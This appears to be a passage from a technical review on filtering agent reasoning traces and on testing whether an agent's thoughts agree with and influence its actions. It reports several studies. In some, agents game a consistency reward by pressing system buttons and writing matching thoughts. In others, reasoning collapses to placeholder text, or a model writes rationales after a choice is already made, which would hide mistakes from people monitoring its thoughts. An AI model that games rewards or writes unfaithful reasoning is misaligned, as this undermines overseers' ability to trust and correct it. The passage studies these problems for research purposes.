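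A model can still be useful as a judge of its own reasoning. Kawabata and Sugawara had Llama-2 7B compare pairs of its own correct-answer solutions in a knockout tournament, then used the winners to train a verifier, a model that chooses the best of several solutions. They tested it on sets of five solutions, each containing one with valid reasoning, two with correct answers but invalid reasoning, and two with wrong answers. On the yes-or-no questions, the verifier trained on tournament winners chose the valid solution 39% of the time, compared with 30% for one trained on any solution with a correct answer and 20% for guessing. However, the tournament favoured longer rationales, increasingly so with more rounds of comparison.

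A related experiment gradually replaced ordinary training solutions with ones that GPT-4 had approved. The verifier became better at finding valid reasoning but chose correct answers at nearly the same rate. A developer who measured only correct answers wouldn't have noticed the improvement.

### When the recording contains one of several valid actions

Checking the thoughts that pass the filter cannot recover sample E, because the filter has already rejected its valid search. In reinforcement learning, this rejection is worse than losing an example, because training makes the rejected action less probable.

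Yang and colleagues reduce this penalty in GUI-Libra, in proportion to how unreliable they expect it to be. They sample a group of actions for the same screen and calculate *p̂*, the share that match the recording. They then multiply every negative advantage in the group by

λ = min(λ₀ + κ*p̂*, 1),

where λ₀ and κ are settings that the developer chooses. The scores of matching actions stay the same. With a positive κ, the penalty for a mismatch is smallest when few samples match, and returns to full strength as the model settles on the recorded action.

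Suppose 2 of 8 samples on the shopping page click Filter. Each match has an advantage of about +1.73 and each mismatch about −0.58. With λ₀ = 0.5 and κ = 1, λ is 0.75, which reduces the penalty for each mismatch to −0.43. If 6 of the 8 click Filter, λ reaches its limit of 1 and the two mismatches receive the full penalty.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, this scaling modestly raised the share of completed phone tasks, from 39.1% to 42.6%, and of web tasks, from 22.2% to 24.4%. Yang and colleagues found the method sensitive to its settings. It also can't identify which mismatches are valid, so in the first group above, a sensible search and an accidental click on an advertisement receive the same reduced penalty. A low match rate may mean that the screen offers several good options, or that the model is misinterpreting the screen, in which case most mismatches should be penalized.

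Yang and colleagues also penalize the model for drifting from its state before reinforcement learning, a penalty that many developers of reasoning models leave out. They found that without it, the agent's reward for matching kept rising while its performance on tests got worse. Across saved copies of the models, the correlation between matching recorded steps and completing phone tasks was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, a small penalty raised task completion from 21.7% to 25.2%, while one fifty times larger lowered it to 20.0%.

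The penalty makes the match a better guide to performance, but partly by keeping the agent close to the choices in the recordings. The model before reinforcement learning had learned from those recordings, so staying near it limits how far the agent can shift towards other valid actions. Those actions become rarer, but the developer is no better able to recognise them.

A judge could in principle save sample E from rejection by deciding that a search would advance the task. But the recording shows the screen that followed the click on Filter, and nobody clicked the search box, so the judge has to predict what would have happened.

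### Recovering good steps from failed runs

Good reasoning is also lost when developers filter whole runs, because a run can fail after many sensible steps. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) worked with runs in which an agent tries to fix a software problem and tests decide whether the fix works. In the dataset they used, 61% of runs had failed, and the usual filter would discard them all. When they labelled 20 runs by hand, they found that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes.

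The method keeps failed runs but doesn't train the model to imitate the harmful steps in them. Claude Sonnet 4 labels each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. During training, harmful steps stay in the context, but the training objective excludes their tokens. The model can therefore learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. The table shows how many problems a 32-billion-parameter model solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, after different kinds of training.

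| Training runs | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| The same, harmful steps masked in failed runs only | 32.2% |
| The same, harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4% |

Training on failed runs alone produced about 90% of the improvement that successful runs did. Outcome filtering still worked better than using every run unchanged. Adding failed runs with their harmful steps masked improved on outcome filtering by only 1.3 points. Slinko and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3 for this gain, but they also found that training the same model twice with different random seeds can shift the result by about 1.1 points.

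The judge was much weaker here than Gemini was on mathematics. It identified only 28% of the harmful steps in the hand-labelled set, and 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. This may explain why masking steps in successful runs lowered the score. Those runs contain fewer harmful steps, so more of the masked steps would be good ones.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) does mask steps in successful runs and reports a gain of more than 2 points. It finds bad steps by looking for terminal error messages rather than relying on a model's judgment. It ignores errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, because an agent investigating a fault needs to trigger those. The two studies used different data, so they don't settle which method is better, but they suggest that masking needs a reliable way to find mistakes. Error messages provide one for code that crashes, but not for a false belief about a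 list of jackets, which produces no error message.

### The tilt towards easy steps

Matching keeps unsound reasoning and rejects sound reasoning more often as steps get harder. It also collects fewer thoughts from hard steps, and some methods for cleaning recordings increase this imbalance. For example, Yang and colleagues keep a recorded step only if a model matches it in at least three of ten tries. This test cannot distinguish a wrong recording from a hard step or from one with several valid actions.

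If a model matches the recorded action 80% of the time, the step will almost certainly pass this test. At 20%, it passes about a third of the time, and at 5%, only about 1 time in 90. On a screen with four equally good actions, even a perfect agent would match the recorded one only a quarter of the time, and the step would pass in fewer than half of cases.

The cleaning still helped overall. Together with the check on click positions, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on recorded phone steps by 4.5 points with one try, and by 6.3 points when any of four tries could match. Removing bad recordings evidently helped this model more than losing the hard steps hurt it. This could change for a stronger model, which has less to gain from training on more easy clicks.

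Developers can correct part of the imbalance by removing easy examples. For reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues dropped many early steps from their recordings because many tasks begin on the same home screen with the same obvious action. They also dropped some phone tasks in favour of web tasks. Together these changes added 0.5 points with one try and 3.7 with four. Shang and colleagues removed every mathematics problem that their partly trained model solved in all eight attempts, which reduced the set from 42,000 problems to 17,300. Further training on the remaining problems raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 77.0% to 80.6%.

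Removing easy examples doesn't bring back the hardest ones, though. Shang and colleagues took most of their problems from an online forum and began by dropping any for which another model reached the listed answer fewer than two times in 16 attempts. This removed problems whose listed answers were wrong, but also problems that were too difficult for that model.

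## Whether the thought and the action agree

A thought agrees with an action if a reader would infer the action from the thought. Sample C fails this test because its thought is a plan to sort the jackets and its action is a click on Filter, but it still passes the matching filter.

A thought can agree with an action without being sound or influencing the action. Sample B agrees with its click on Filter even though it misdescribes the page. A thought can also influence an action without agreeing with it. The mention of sorting in sample C might have led the agent to click in that row of buttons when it might otherwise have clicked the search box. Sample D is too vague to agree with or contradict any click.

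### Comparing the thought and the action with the recording

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, measured how often the thoughts and actions of phone agents come apart. At each step the agent writes a thought *t* and takes an action *â*, and the recording contains the action *a*\*. A second model, the evaluator, infers an action *f*(*t*) from the thought. Four scores follow, each an average over all steps:

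- Exact match: EM = average of **1**(*â* = *a*\*)
- Ground-truth alignment: GTA = average of **1**(*f*(*t*) = *a*\*)
- Execution gap: EG = average of **1**(*f*(*t*) = *a*\* and *â* ≠ *a*\*)
- Reasoning gap: RG = average of **1**(*f*(*t*) ≠ *a*\* and *â* = *a*\*)

Every step falls into one of four quadrants, shown here with cases from the shopping page.

| | Thought implies the recorded action | Thought implies another action |
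|---|---|---|
| Action matches | Ideal (samples A and B) | Reasoning gap (sample C) |
| Action doesn't match | Execution gap (a plan to open Filter, then a click on Sort) | Both wrong (sample E) |

The quadrant names are misleading if read as judgments of the reasoning. Sample B counts as ideal despite its false belief, and sample E counts as wrong twice although its thought is sound and agrees with its click.

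A matching filter keeps only the steps in the top row. In those steps, the thought implies a different action from the one taken exactly when there is a reasoning gap, so RG/EM is the share of kept steps with this mismatch.

### How often the gaps occur

Dong and colleagues tested six models from three families of phone agents: AgentCPM-GUI, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl. They used three sets of recordings: AndroidControl, AITZ and CAGUI (which covers Chinese apps). Each cell in the table below gives the execution gap, then the reasoning gap, as percentages of all steps. The DPO version of UI-TARS was trained further on pairs of better and worse outputs.

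| Agent | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B, fine-tuned | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B, DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

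The execution gap was larger than the reasoning gap in 14 of the 18 combinations, meaning the agent more often described the right action but failed to carry it out than described a different action but took the right one. The reasoning gap was larger for AgentCPM-GUI on both AITZ and CAGUI, and for the two earlier versions of UI-TARS on AITZ. Dong and colleagues think these agents learned shortcuts from the screen to the action during fine-tuning, and that AITZ's long and sometimes inconsistent thoughts contributed, but they don't test this explanation.

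Dividing RG by EM gives the share of matching actions that followed a thought implying a different action, which is the figure that matters for the filter. This share ranged from 3% to 16%. For the DPO version of UI-TARS, it was 16% on AITZ but under 4% on the other two datasets, so it depends heavily on the data.

Dong and colleagues also compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl and found that both gaps shrank with size. They say the largest models still have an execution gap above 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the 9.2% they report for the 7-billion-parameter models. GUI-Owl doesn't follow the trend consistently, because its larger version has a larger reasoning gap on two of the three datasets.

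### Errors in the evaluator

The evaluator is AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which is also one of the agents under test. It receives the thought, the history *H* and the current screenshot *o*, and chooses the most probable action:

*f*(*t*) = argmaxₐ P(*a* | *t*, *H*, *o*).

Dong and colleagues include the screenshot because a thought such as "click the confirm button below" doesn't identify a position on its own. But the evaluator can then find the right action without using the thought. Given sample D and the shopping page, it might click Filter because the button is prominent, and the empty thought would count as implying the recorded action. This would make the reasoning gap look smaller than it is. Ye, Zhang and colleagues check their phone data by predicting the action from the thought alone, which avoids this problem.

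To validate the evaluator, two experts judged whether each of 1,800 thoughts implied the recorded action, with 200 thoughts for each pairing of three agents and three datasets. Dong and colleagues kept the 1,431 cases on which both experts gave the same definite answer. The evaluator's answer matched theirs in 77% to 94% of these cases across agents and datasets, and in about 86% overall. Its accuracy on the other 369 cases, which were presumably harder, is unknown. The experts also saw the recorded action before judging the thought, which may have made them lenient.

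An error rate of 14% is larger than any reasoning gap in the table. When the evaluator misreads a good thought before a matching action, that step wrongly counts toward the reasoning gap. The evaluator's accuracy was lowest, at 77%, for AgentCPM-GUI on AITZ, one of the four combinations with a larger reasoning gap. The experts checked only version 1.5 of UI-TARS, not the two earlier versions with large reasoning gaps on AITZ.

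Strict matching also adds to the count of reasoning gaps. In Dong and colleagues' example, an agent looking for podcasts in a news app plans to click the back button in the top left corner, then presses the phone's own back key, as the person in the recording did. Most readers would say that the thought and the action agree.

These results also can't be attributed to the matching filter, because UI-TARS learned from explanations of given actions as well as from bootstrapped thoughts.

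### Matching removes many disagreements

Keeping only traces whose action matches the known one should improve agreement between thought and action, since an agent that departs from its own plan has often made a mistake. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide data to test this in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. They had three larger models each choose an action 32 times for every thought GUI-Owl-7B had written. They then combined the three models' most frequent choices and compared the result with GUI-Owl-7B's actual action.

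| | Thought and action agree | Thought and action disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Action matches the recording | 5,531 | 456 |
| Action doesn't match | 1,976 | 2,037 |

Before filtering, the thought and the action disagree in 25% of the 10,000 pairs. Among the pairs whose action matches the recording, 7.6% disagree. An action that agrees with its thought matches the recording 74% of the time, compared with 18% for one that doesn't, so a match multiplies the odds of agreement by about four.

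Some of the 456 are probably false alarms. On a hand-picked test set, the method wrongly flagged 51 of 324 agreeing pairs, or 16%, and missed 15 of 324 disagreeing ones. At that false alarm rate, it would have flagged over 900 of the 5,987 matching actions even if every action agreed with its thought. So the test set must be harder than ordinary matching steps, and its error rates can't be used to correct the 7.6%.

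Disagreement is rarer in software engineering. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled by hand whether each action followed from its thought in 120 runs of three program-repair agents, a total of 2,822 steps. The action didn't follow in 1.4% of steps for RepairAgent, 3.2% for OpenHands and 3.7% for AutoCodeRover. These rates may be lower partly because the action only had to follow logically from the thought, which is a looser standard, and partly because a text command has no screen position to get wrong.

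All three agents had more disagreements in failed runs. The rate was 4.8% in AutoCodeRover's failed runs and zero in its successful ones. For OpenHands, the rates were 3.5% and 1.0%. For RepairAgent, 12 of 30 failed runs contained at least one disagreement, compared with 1 of 10 successful runs. Part of that difference is explained by length, since RepairAgent's failed runs were nearly twice as long. At a constant rate of 0.8% per step, about 16% of 22-step runs and 27% of 40-step runs would contain a disagreement.

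One disagreement can still waste many steps. In a run on a bug called Compress_13, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. It was close to the correct patch at step 6, yet the run continued to step 38. Bouzenia and Pradel recommend that agents check each action against the thought before it, though they note that their data show only correlations.

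### What training does to agreement

When a pair like sample C enters the training data, fine-tuning makes a click on Filter more likely after a thought about sorting. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the effect of such pairs in *PACT*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter phone agent with GRPO. In one variant, whenever the agent took a wrong action, they also trained it to prefer the recorded action after the same thought, even if that thought pointed to a different action. Agreement on AndroidControl fell from 83.7% to 80.0%. When the agent also received an instruction for each step, it fell from 86.4% to 78.5%.

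In another variant, they did this only when the thought already stated the recorded action and the agent had done something else. Agreement then rose to 86.4% and 88.1%. The two variants also differ in how many examples they use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this condition, but it suggests that developers should remove pairs like sample C before training.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can also reduce agreement. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), this training raised the accuracy of a model that reasons about images from 51% to 54%, but the share of responses whose reasoning and answer were inconsistent rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) also found that GRPO raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions but reduced consistency. Both results come from question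 answering, and phone agents may not show the same decline.

### Rewarding agreement

A developer can make the reward depend partly on whether the reasoning and the action agree. For multiple-choice questions, *CLARity* (2025) uses a small language model to identify which option the reasoning supports. The response loses reward if the final answer is a different option or if the reasoning doesn't clearly support any option.

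Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, use keyword rules for phone agents. A program searches the thought for words that signal an intention, such as typing, tapping, swiping or going back, and for details such as the text to enter or the direction of a swipe. It gives the pair a score *s* between −1 and 1. The score is positive if the action fits these cues, about zero if the thought is too vague to check, and negative if the two conflict. The total reward is

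*r* = 0.85 · *R*(match) + 0.15 · (*s* + 1)/2.

An action that fully matches the known action scores 1 if *s* = 1, 0.925 if *s* = 0, and 0.85 if *s* = −1. A wrong action that perfectly fits its thought scores 0.15 if it gets no partial credit for matching the known action. Agreement between thought and action therefore mainly separates actions that match the known action about equally well.

The rules are coarse. If sample C said "I will tap Sort", it would probably count as consistent, because the thought and the action both involve a tap and the cues that Hu and colleagues list don't include which button to tap. Of the 108 disagreements that Qu and colleagues examined, 40 were of this kind, with the right type of action but the wrong target.

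Hu and colleagues tested their agent on 954 ordinary steps and 677 traps. In the traps, they altered the screen or the instruction so that the recorded action no longer made sense and the agent was supposed to back out. They trained with standard GRPO and with a modified version, GuAE, which keeps a learning signal when all the samples in a group earn the same reward.

| Training | Contradictory pairs | Traps handled correctly | Ordinary steps correct |
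|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.7% | 76.8% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with consistency reward | 16.3% | 78.3% | 64.4% |
| GuAE | 23.0% | 78.6% | 66.4% |
| GuAE with consistency reward | 17.2% | 80.2% | 65.6% |

Contradictory pairs made up 27.6% of the total before reinforcement learning, so ordinary GRPO didn't increase them here as it did in the question-answering studies. The consistency reward reduced them substantially, but the same rules were used for both the reward and the measurement, so the agent may partly have learned to use the expected keywords. Hu and colleagues mention a manual audit that supported the rules, but give no figures from it. The effects on performance were small, with 10 or 11 more traps and 7 to 17 fewer ordinary steps handled correctly.

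When Hu and colleagues rewarded an agent only for consistency between its thought and its action, it got 5.7% of ordinary steps right. It chose the right type of action on 6% of ordinary steps and on 98% of traps, where the right action is a system button such as Back or Home. It had apparently learned to press a system button almost every time and to write a thought that matched.

Cai and colleagues point out a related weakness, which is that a consistency reward doesn't determine whether the thought or the action should change when the two contradict each other. If an agent plans to tap the right button but taps the wrong one, it can earn the reward by correcting the tap or by writing a plan that justifies the mistake. The second fix would leave someone monitoring the agent's thoughts worse off, because it removes the contradiction that could have alerted them.

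Their method, PACT, uses the recorded action to decide when to make the agent's action follow its thought. If the thought states the recorded action but the agent does something else, PACT removes the penalty from the words of the plan and trains the agent to prefer the recorded action after that thought. The agent completed 80 of 116 phone tasks with PACT, compared with 70 with ordinary GRPO, and a desktop version completed 163 of 369 tasks, compared with 151. PACT doesn't change a correct action that follows a wrong plan, because matching the plan would make the action wrong. It therefore reduces execution gaps but doesn't repair pairs like sample C.

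### A cheap check with a narrow result

A developer can check agreement without a recorded action or a working copy of the program, so the check can be applied to old data, to rejected samples such as E, or to a working agent before it clicks. Keyword rules take almost no compute, but they make mistakes. In Cai and colleagues' evaluation, a thought that mentioned an app's "Home" tab could count as a plan to press the phone's Home key. A model is a better judge, and mistakes matter less when cleaning a dataset than when measuring an agent. Suppose 8% of kept thoughts disagree with their actions, and Qu and colleagues' method makes errors at the rates found on its test set. Dropping every flagged pair would leave under 1% disagreeing, but would also discard 16% of the good pairs.

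The remaining thoughts could still be unsound. Cai and colleagues examined 24 difficult steps on which two versions of their agent both acted as they had planned. People checking the screenshots found that PACT's plan was wrong on 6 of these steps, while the version that didn't protect correct plans from the penalty had a wrong plan on 11.

When an agent writes that it will sort the jackets and then clicks Filter, the stated plan didn't determine the click, so disagreement gives some evidence about whether the thought influences the action. Agreement gives much less, because an agent can score 100% on agreement either by following its plan or by picking a button from the screenshot and then describing its choice.

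## Whether the thought influences the action

An agent that uses its written thought to choose a button can produce the same thought and click as an agent that chose the button before writing the thought. To tell them apart, a developer has to change the thought and see whether the action changes.

### Changing the thought and nothing else

A language model computes its action only from the text and images in its context. A developer can therefore put a different thought in the same place and leave the instruction, history and screenshot as they were. For a context *x*, an original thought *t* and a substitute *t*′, the effect on an action *a* is

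P(*a* | *x*, *t*) − P(*a* | *x*, *t*′).

The thought has causal influence if some substitute makes this difference clearly different from zero. Different substitutes test different things, as sample A from the shopping page shows. Its thought is that the list mixes all materials and prices, and that the Filter panel should let the agent choose waterproof jackets and set a price limit.

| Change to sample A's thought | What it would mean if the agent stopped clicking Filter |
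|---|---|
| Delete it | Having a thought matters, perhaps only because of its length |
| Replace it with the same number of dots | The words matter, and not only the number of tokens |
| Replace it with a thought about another website | The thought has to be about this page |
| Name Sort instead of Filter | The name of the button matters |
| Say the list is already filtered, but still name Filter | The reasoning matters, beyond the name of the button |

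The length of the thought needs its own test because every extra token gives the model more computation before it acts, regardless of the token's content. The button name also needs a separate test because the model can copy it from the last sentence of the thought without using the rest.

Such tests go back to two papers from 2023. Turpin and colleagues biased models' answers, for instance by making (A) the correct option in every worked example, and found that the models' explanations did not mention the bias. Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with filler.

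Deleting a thought and checking whether the action changes can fail to detect the thought's influence. If the thought and the screenshot both suggest clicking Filter, the agent may click Filter even without the thought, yet follow the thought whenever the two conflict. Planting a conflicting thought would reveal this. But a response to a planted thought shows only that the model can follow text, and the model's own thoughts may rarely contain anything that it couldn't get from the screenshot.

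### An agent that has to keep track of locks

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separated content from length in agents that manage files. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. After some of its commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. The full history stays in context, so the agent always has enough information to work out which files are locked, but it has to combine several events to do so.

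Without thoughts, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were on a locked file. With a thought before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the context. For Qwen3.5-9B, thoughts lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

Mouseli and Moayedi then replaced the thoughts at saved points in the runs. Replacing them with dots of the same length, a thought from another episode, or even an accurate table of every file's lock and location did not reproduce the benefit, so the agent needed more than the right facts. When they inserted a thought written for a history that differed in one lock, the agent acted on the thought rather than on its actual history. In this task, then, the content of the thought influences the action.

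Thoughts can also influence later steps. In one test, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, but the background job then locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without a new thought, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if the note was still in the context and in 10 if it wasn't. With both the note and a new thought, it moved the file in 21. The false belief about the jackets in Sample B could influence the next step in the same way.

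### Two measures of how a model uses its reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two measures to test whether outcome-based training makes reasoning more influential. It might be expected to, since a model that uses its thoughts well should get more answers right.

*Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) compares the model's answer after the full reasoning with its answer after only part of it. For a question *q*, reasoning *t* of *T* tokens and the model's answer *y*, let *p*ₖ be the probability of *y* when the reasoning stops after *k* tokens and the model has to answer at once. Let *p* be the probability after all *T* tokens. Then

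CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ ‖ *p*).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the answer *y* and any other answer, so

JS(*p*ₖ ‖ *p*) = *h*((*p*ₖ + *p*)/2) − (*h*(*p*ₖ) + *h*(*p*))/2,

where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) is the entropy. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token on, every term is zero and so is CIR. If the probability is 0.1 for the first 80% of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.9, each early term is 0.53 bits and CIR is 0.42.

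*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) measures whether another model can get the answer from the reasoning alone. A program deletes exact copies of the answer from the reasoning, which leaves *t*′. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini, then follows *t*′ to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if *ŷ*(*q*, *t*′) = *ŷ*(*t*′), and 0 otherwise.

SR is closer to a measure of whether the thought agrees with the action than of whether it influences the action. It resembles the check that Ye, Zhang and colleagues used for phone agents, in which a model predicts the action from the thought alone. SR is lenient because reasoning that skips steps can still score 1.

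CIR has limits as a test of influence. Cutting the reasoning short removes both content and length, so a high score doesn't show which one the answer depended on. It also makes the model answer halfway through a sentence, an unfamiliar situation that could lower *p*ₖ by itself. A score near zero is easier to interpret because it means the model could give the same answer almost from the start.

### What outcome rewards did to the reasoning

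Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 puzzle tasks, such as rotating a matrix, sorting words or finding a shortest path. They used GRPO with 20,000 examples per task and a reward based only on the answer. Accuracy generally rose, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

Reasoning that started with little influence tended to stay that way. The rank correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In an extreme case, another model, Llama 3.2-3B, was trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, and by the end its whole reasoning was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

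If the reasoning on some tasks has no influence, a model should learn those tasks equally well without it. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained more models to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both finished below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 0.053 less accurate than those trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one score was higher, they were 0.18 more accurate. This is good support for CIR and SR together, because a separate experiment found that reasoning with low scores on both was unnecessary.

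On the hardest level of a collection of competition math problems, however, outcome-based training raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56. These problems are probably harder to solve by guessing or taking shortcuts than a matrix rotation is.

### Two remedies

The first remedy is to show the model some good reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both scores had finished near zero. They asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to explain its solutions as if to a student, and fine-tuned the small model on these explanations with the final answers left out. They then applied ordinary outcome-based training.

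With no explanations, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 and SR from about 0.2 to below 0.1. Two or eight explanations brought SR to between 0.45 and 0.5. With 64, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. With 512, SR rose to about 0.75. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without explanations and finished between roughly 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets of explanations.

The second remedy needs no expert. It adds one of the two scores to the reward:

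reward = outcome + α · SR, or reward = outcome + β · CIR.

Yu and colleagues found that α = 1 and β = 1 worked best. To save computation, they measured CIR at ten points in the reasoning instead of at every token. Rewarding either property generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The extra reward didn't help the model solve tasks it could hardly solve before.

A model could in principle earn a CIR reward by writing misleading text early on, so that its answer becomes likely only at the end. The rise in SR counts against this, since misleading text should confuse the verifier. But a model can also raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues tested a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and still found gains.

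### From reinforcement learning to filtering

Yu and colleagues conclude that rewarding a correct answer doesn't encourage a model to use its thoughts if it can find the answer without them. A filter that compares actions should have the same weakness, though they didn't test one. The link between initial and final scores also suggests that selecting by outcome won't make thoughts influence actions if they don't already do so in the sampling model.

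The reasoning collapsed only after many rounds of training on one kind of puzzle, so a collapse is less likely after a single round of filtering.

Whether a thought influences the action also depends on the model reading it. Even if a thought determined the click for the checkpoint that wrote it, a model trained on that thought may learn to click from the screenshot instead. Training rewards the new model for predicting the recorded action from the context and the thought together, and either alone can be enough to predict it. If most thoughts kept by the filter end by naming the button, the model can easily predict the click by copying the name. Training could then increase the influence of the last sentence without increasing that of the earlier reasoning.

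### A robot that did not follow its corrected thoughts

Two studies of agents seem to contradict each other. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. At each turn, the model receives camera images and an instruction, writes a thought about the scene, and then produces ten short movements. The researchers replaced its thoughts in 100 episodes and let the robot carry out the resulting movements. The last column shows how often the gripper command differed from the one in the original run.

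| Thought given to the robot | Tasks completed | Gripper commands changed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| A correct one | 89% | 19.1% |
| Its own, with claims about holding an object reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Its own, with the objects changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Its own, with the positions changed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Its own, with the intended action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
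| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The thoughts had some effect, since changing them altered about a fifth of the gripper commands, but the alterations didn't match the meaning of the new text. Changing "grasp" to "release" altered fewer commands than gibberish did, and it didn't make the robot fail more often. No version detectably changed how close the gripper came to its target. Some of the altered commands may be due to timing, because two runs that diverge slightly can close the gripper at different moments.

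With only 100 episodes, the experiment can't rule out effects on task completion of up to about 10 percentage points. But Karnik and colleagues found a similar result in a larger test, where they trained a separate model to detect when a thought was going wrong and steer its wording towards a correct one. The accuracy of claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, while task completion over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

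Without steering, when a thought described an upcoming grasp or release, the gripper moved as described in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and did not move noticeably in the rest. The cases without noticeable movement are weak evidence that the thought failed to influence the action, since an arm may need several turns to reach an object before it can grasp it. This delay is a less plausible explanation for the movements in the opposite direction.

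The same steering method did work on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, the model was turning left on a yellow arrow but planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. It slowed down when given a thought that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop. In the 300 most difficult simulated drives, steering the model's thoughts reduced the share with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. So the robot's failure to respond to corrected thoughts doesn't extend to all models that reason before they move.

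### A grid world where one sentence changed the move

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found that their agent's reasoning strongly influenced its actions. The agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small maze drawn in text to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it reasons at length before choosing left, right, up or down. Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many points and forced a choice, so they could track which move the model preferred as it reasoned.

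One experiment combined the maze from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had originally led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in that maze. This held whether the experiment used the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning. The result for the first 10% is surprisingly strong, because in ordinary runs the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of its own reasoning. The chosen pairs may therefore not be typical.

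A second experiment added a single sentence saying that, on another look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. When the move the model would eventually make had a probability below 0.7, the model switched every time. When that probability was 0.95 or more, the model still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases, so the meaning of the added sentence caused most of the effect.

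That experiment tests the effect of naming an action more than the effect of the reasoning for it. The inserted sentence names an action without giving a reason, and the model usually takes that action. Similarly, if an agent trained on kept traces responds strongly to the last sentence of its reasoning, that is little evidence about whether the earlier sentences influence what it does.

The tracking data are better evidence of what the model's own reasoning does. The model switched between moves six times on average before settling on a final preference, which it did at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. When it also stated its choice in words, the preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. The first half of a trace can therefore determine the move, while much of the second half supports a choice already made. If agents on real screens behave similarly,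 a single kept thought could contain both kinds of text, and the match doesn't show where one ends and the other begins.

### Why both results can be true

Another study of DeepThinkVLA, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), helps to reconcile the two. It used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the images alone don't show which task the robot should do. The researchers replaced the object names in the instruction, the thought or both. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box".

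| Instruction | Thought | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Wrong objects | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the robot was given a wrong instruction, adding a correct thought raised success by 47.8 points, with improvement on all ten tasks. Only the thought named the real goal, so the robot must have used its content. But success was still 38.0 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points, so the thought influenced the robot's actions less than they expected.

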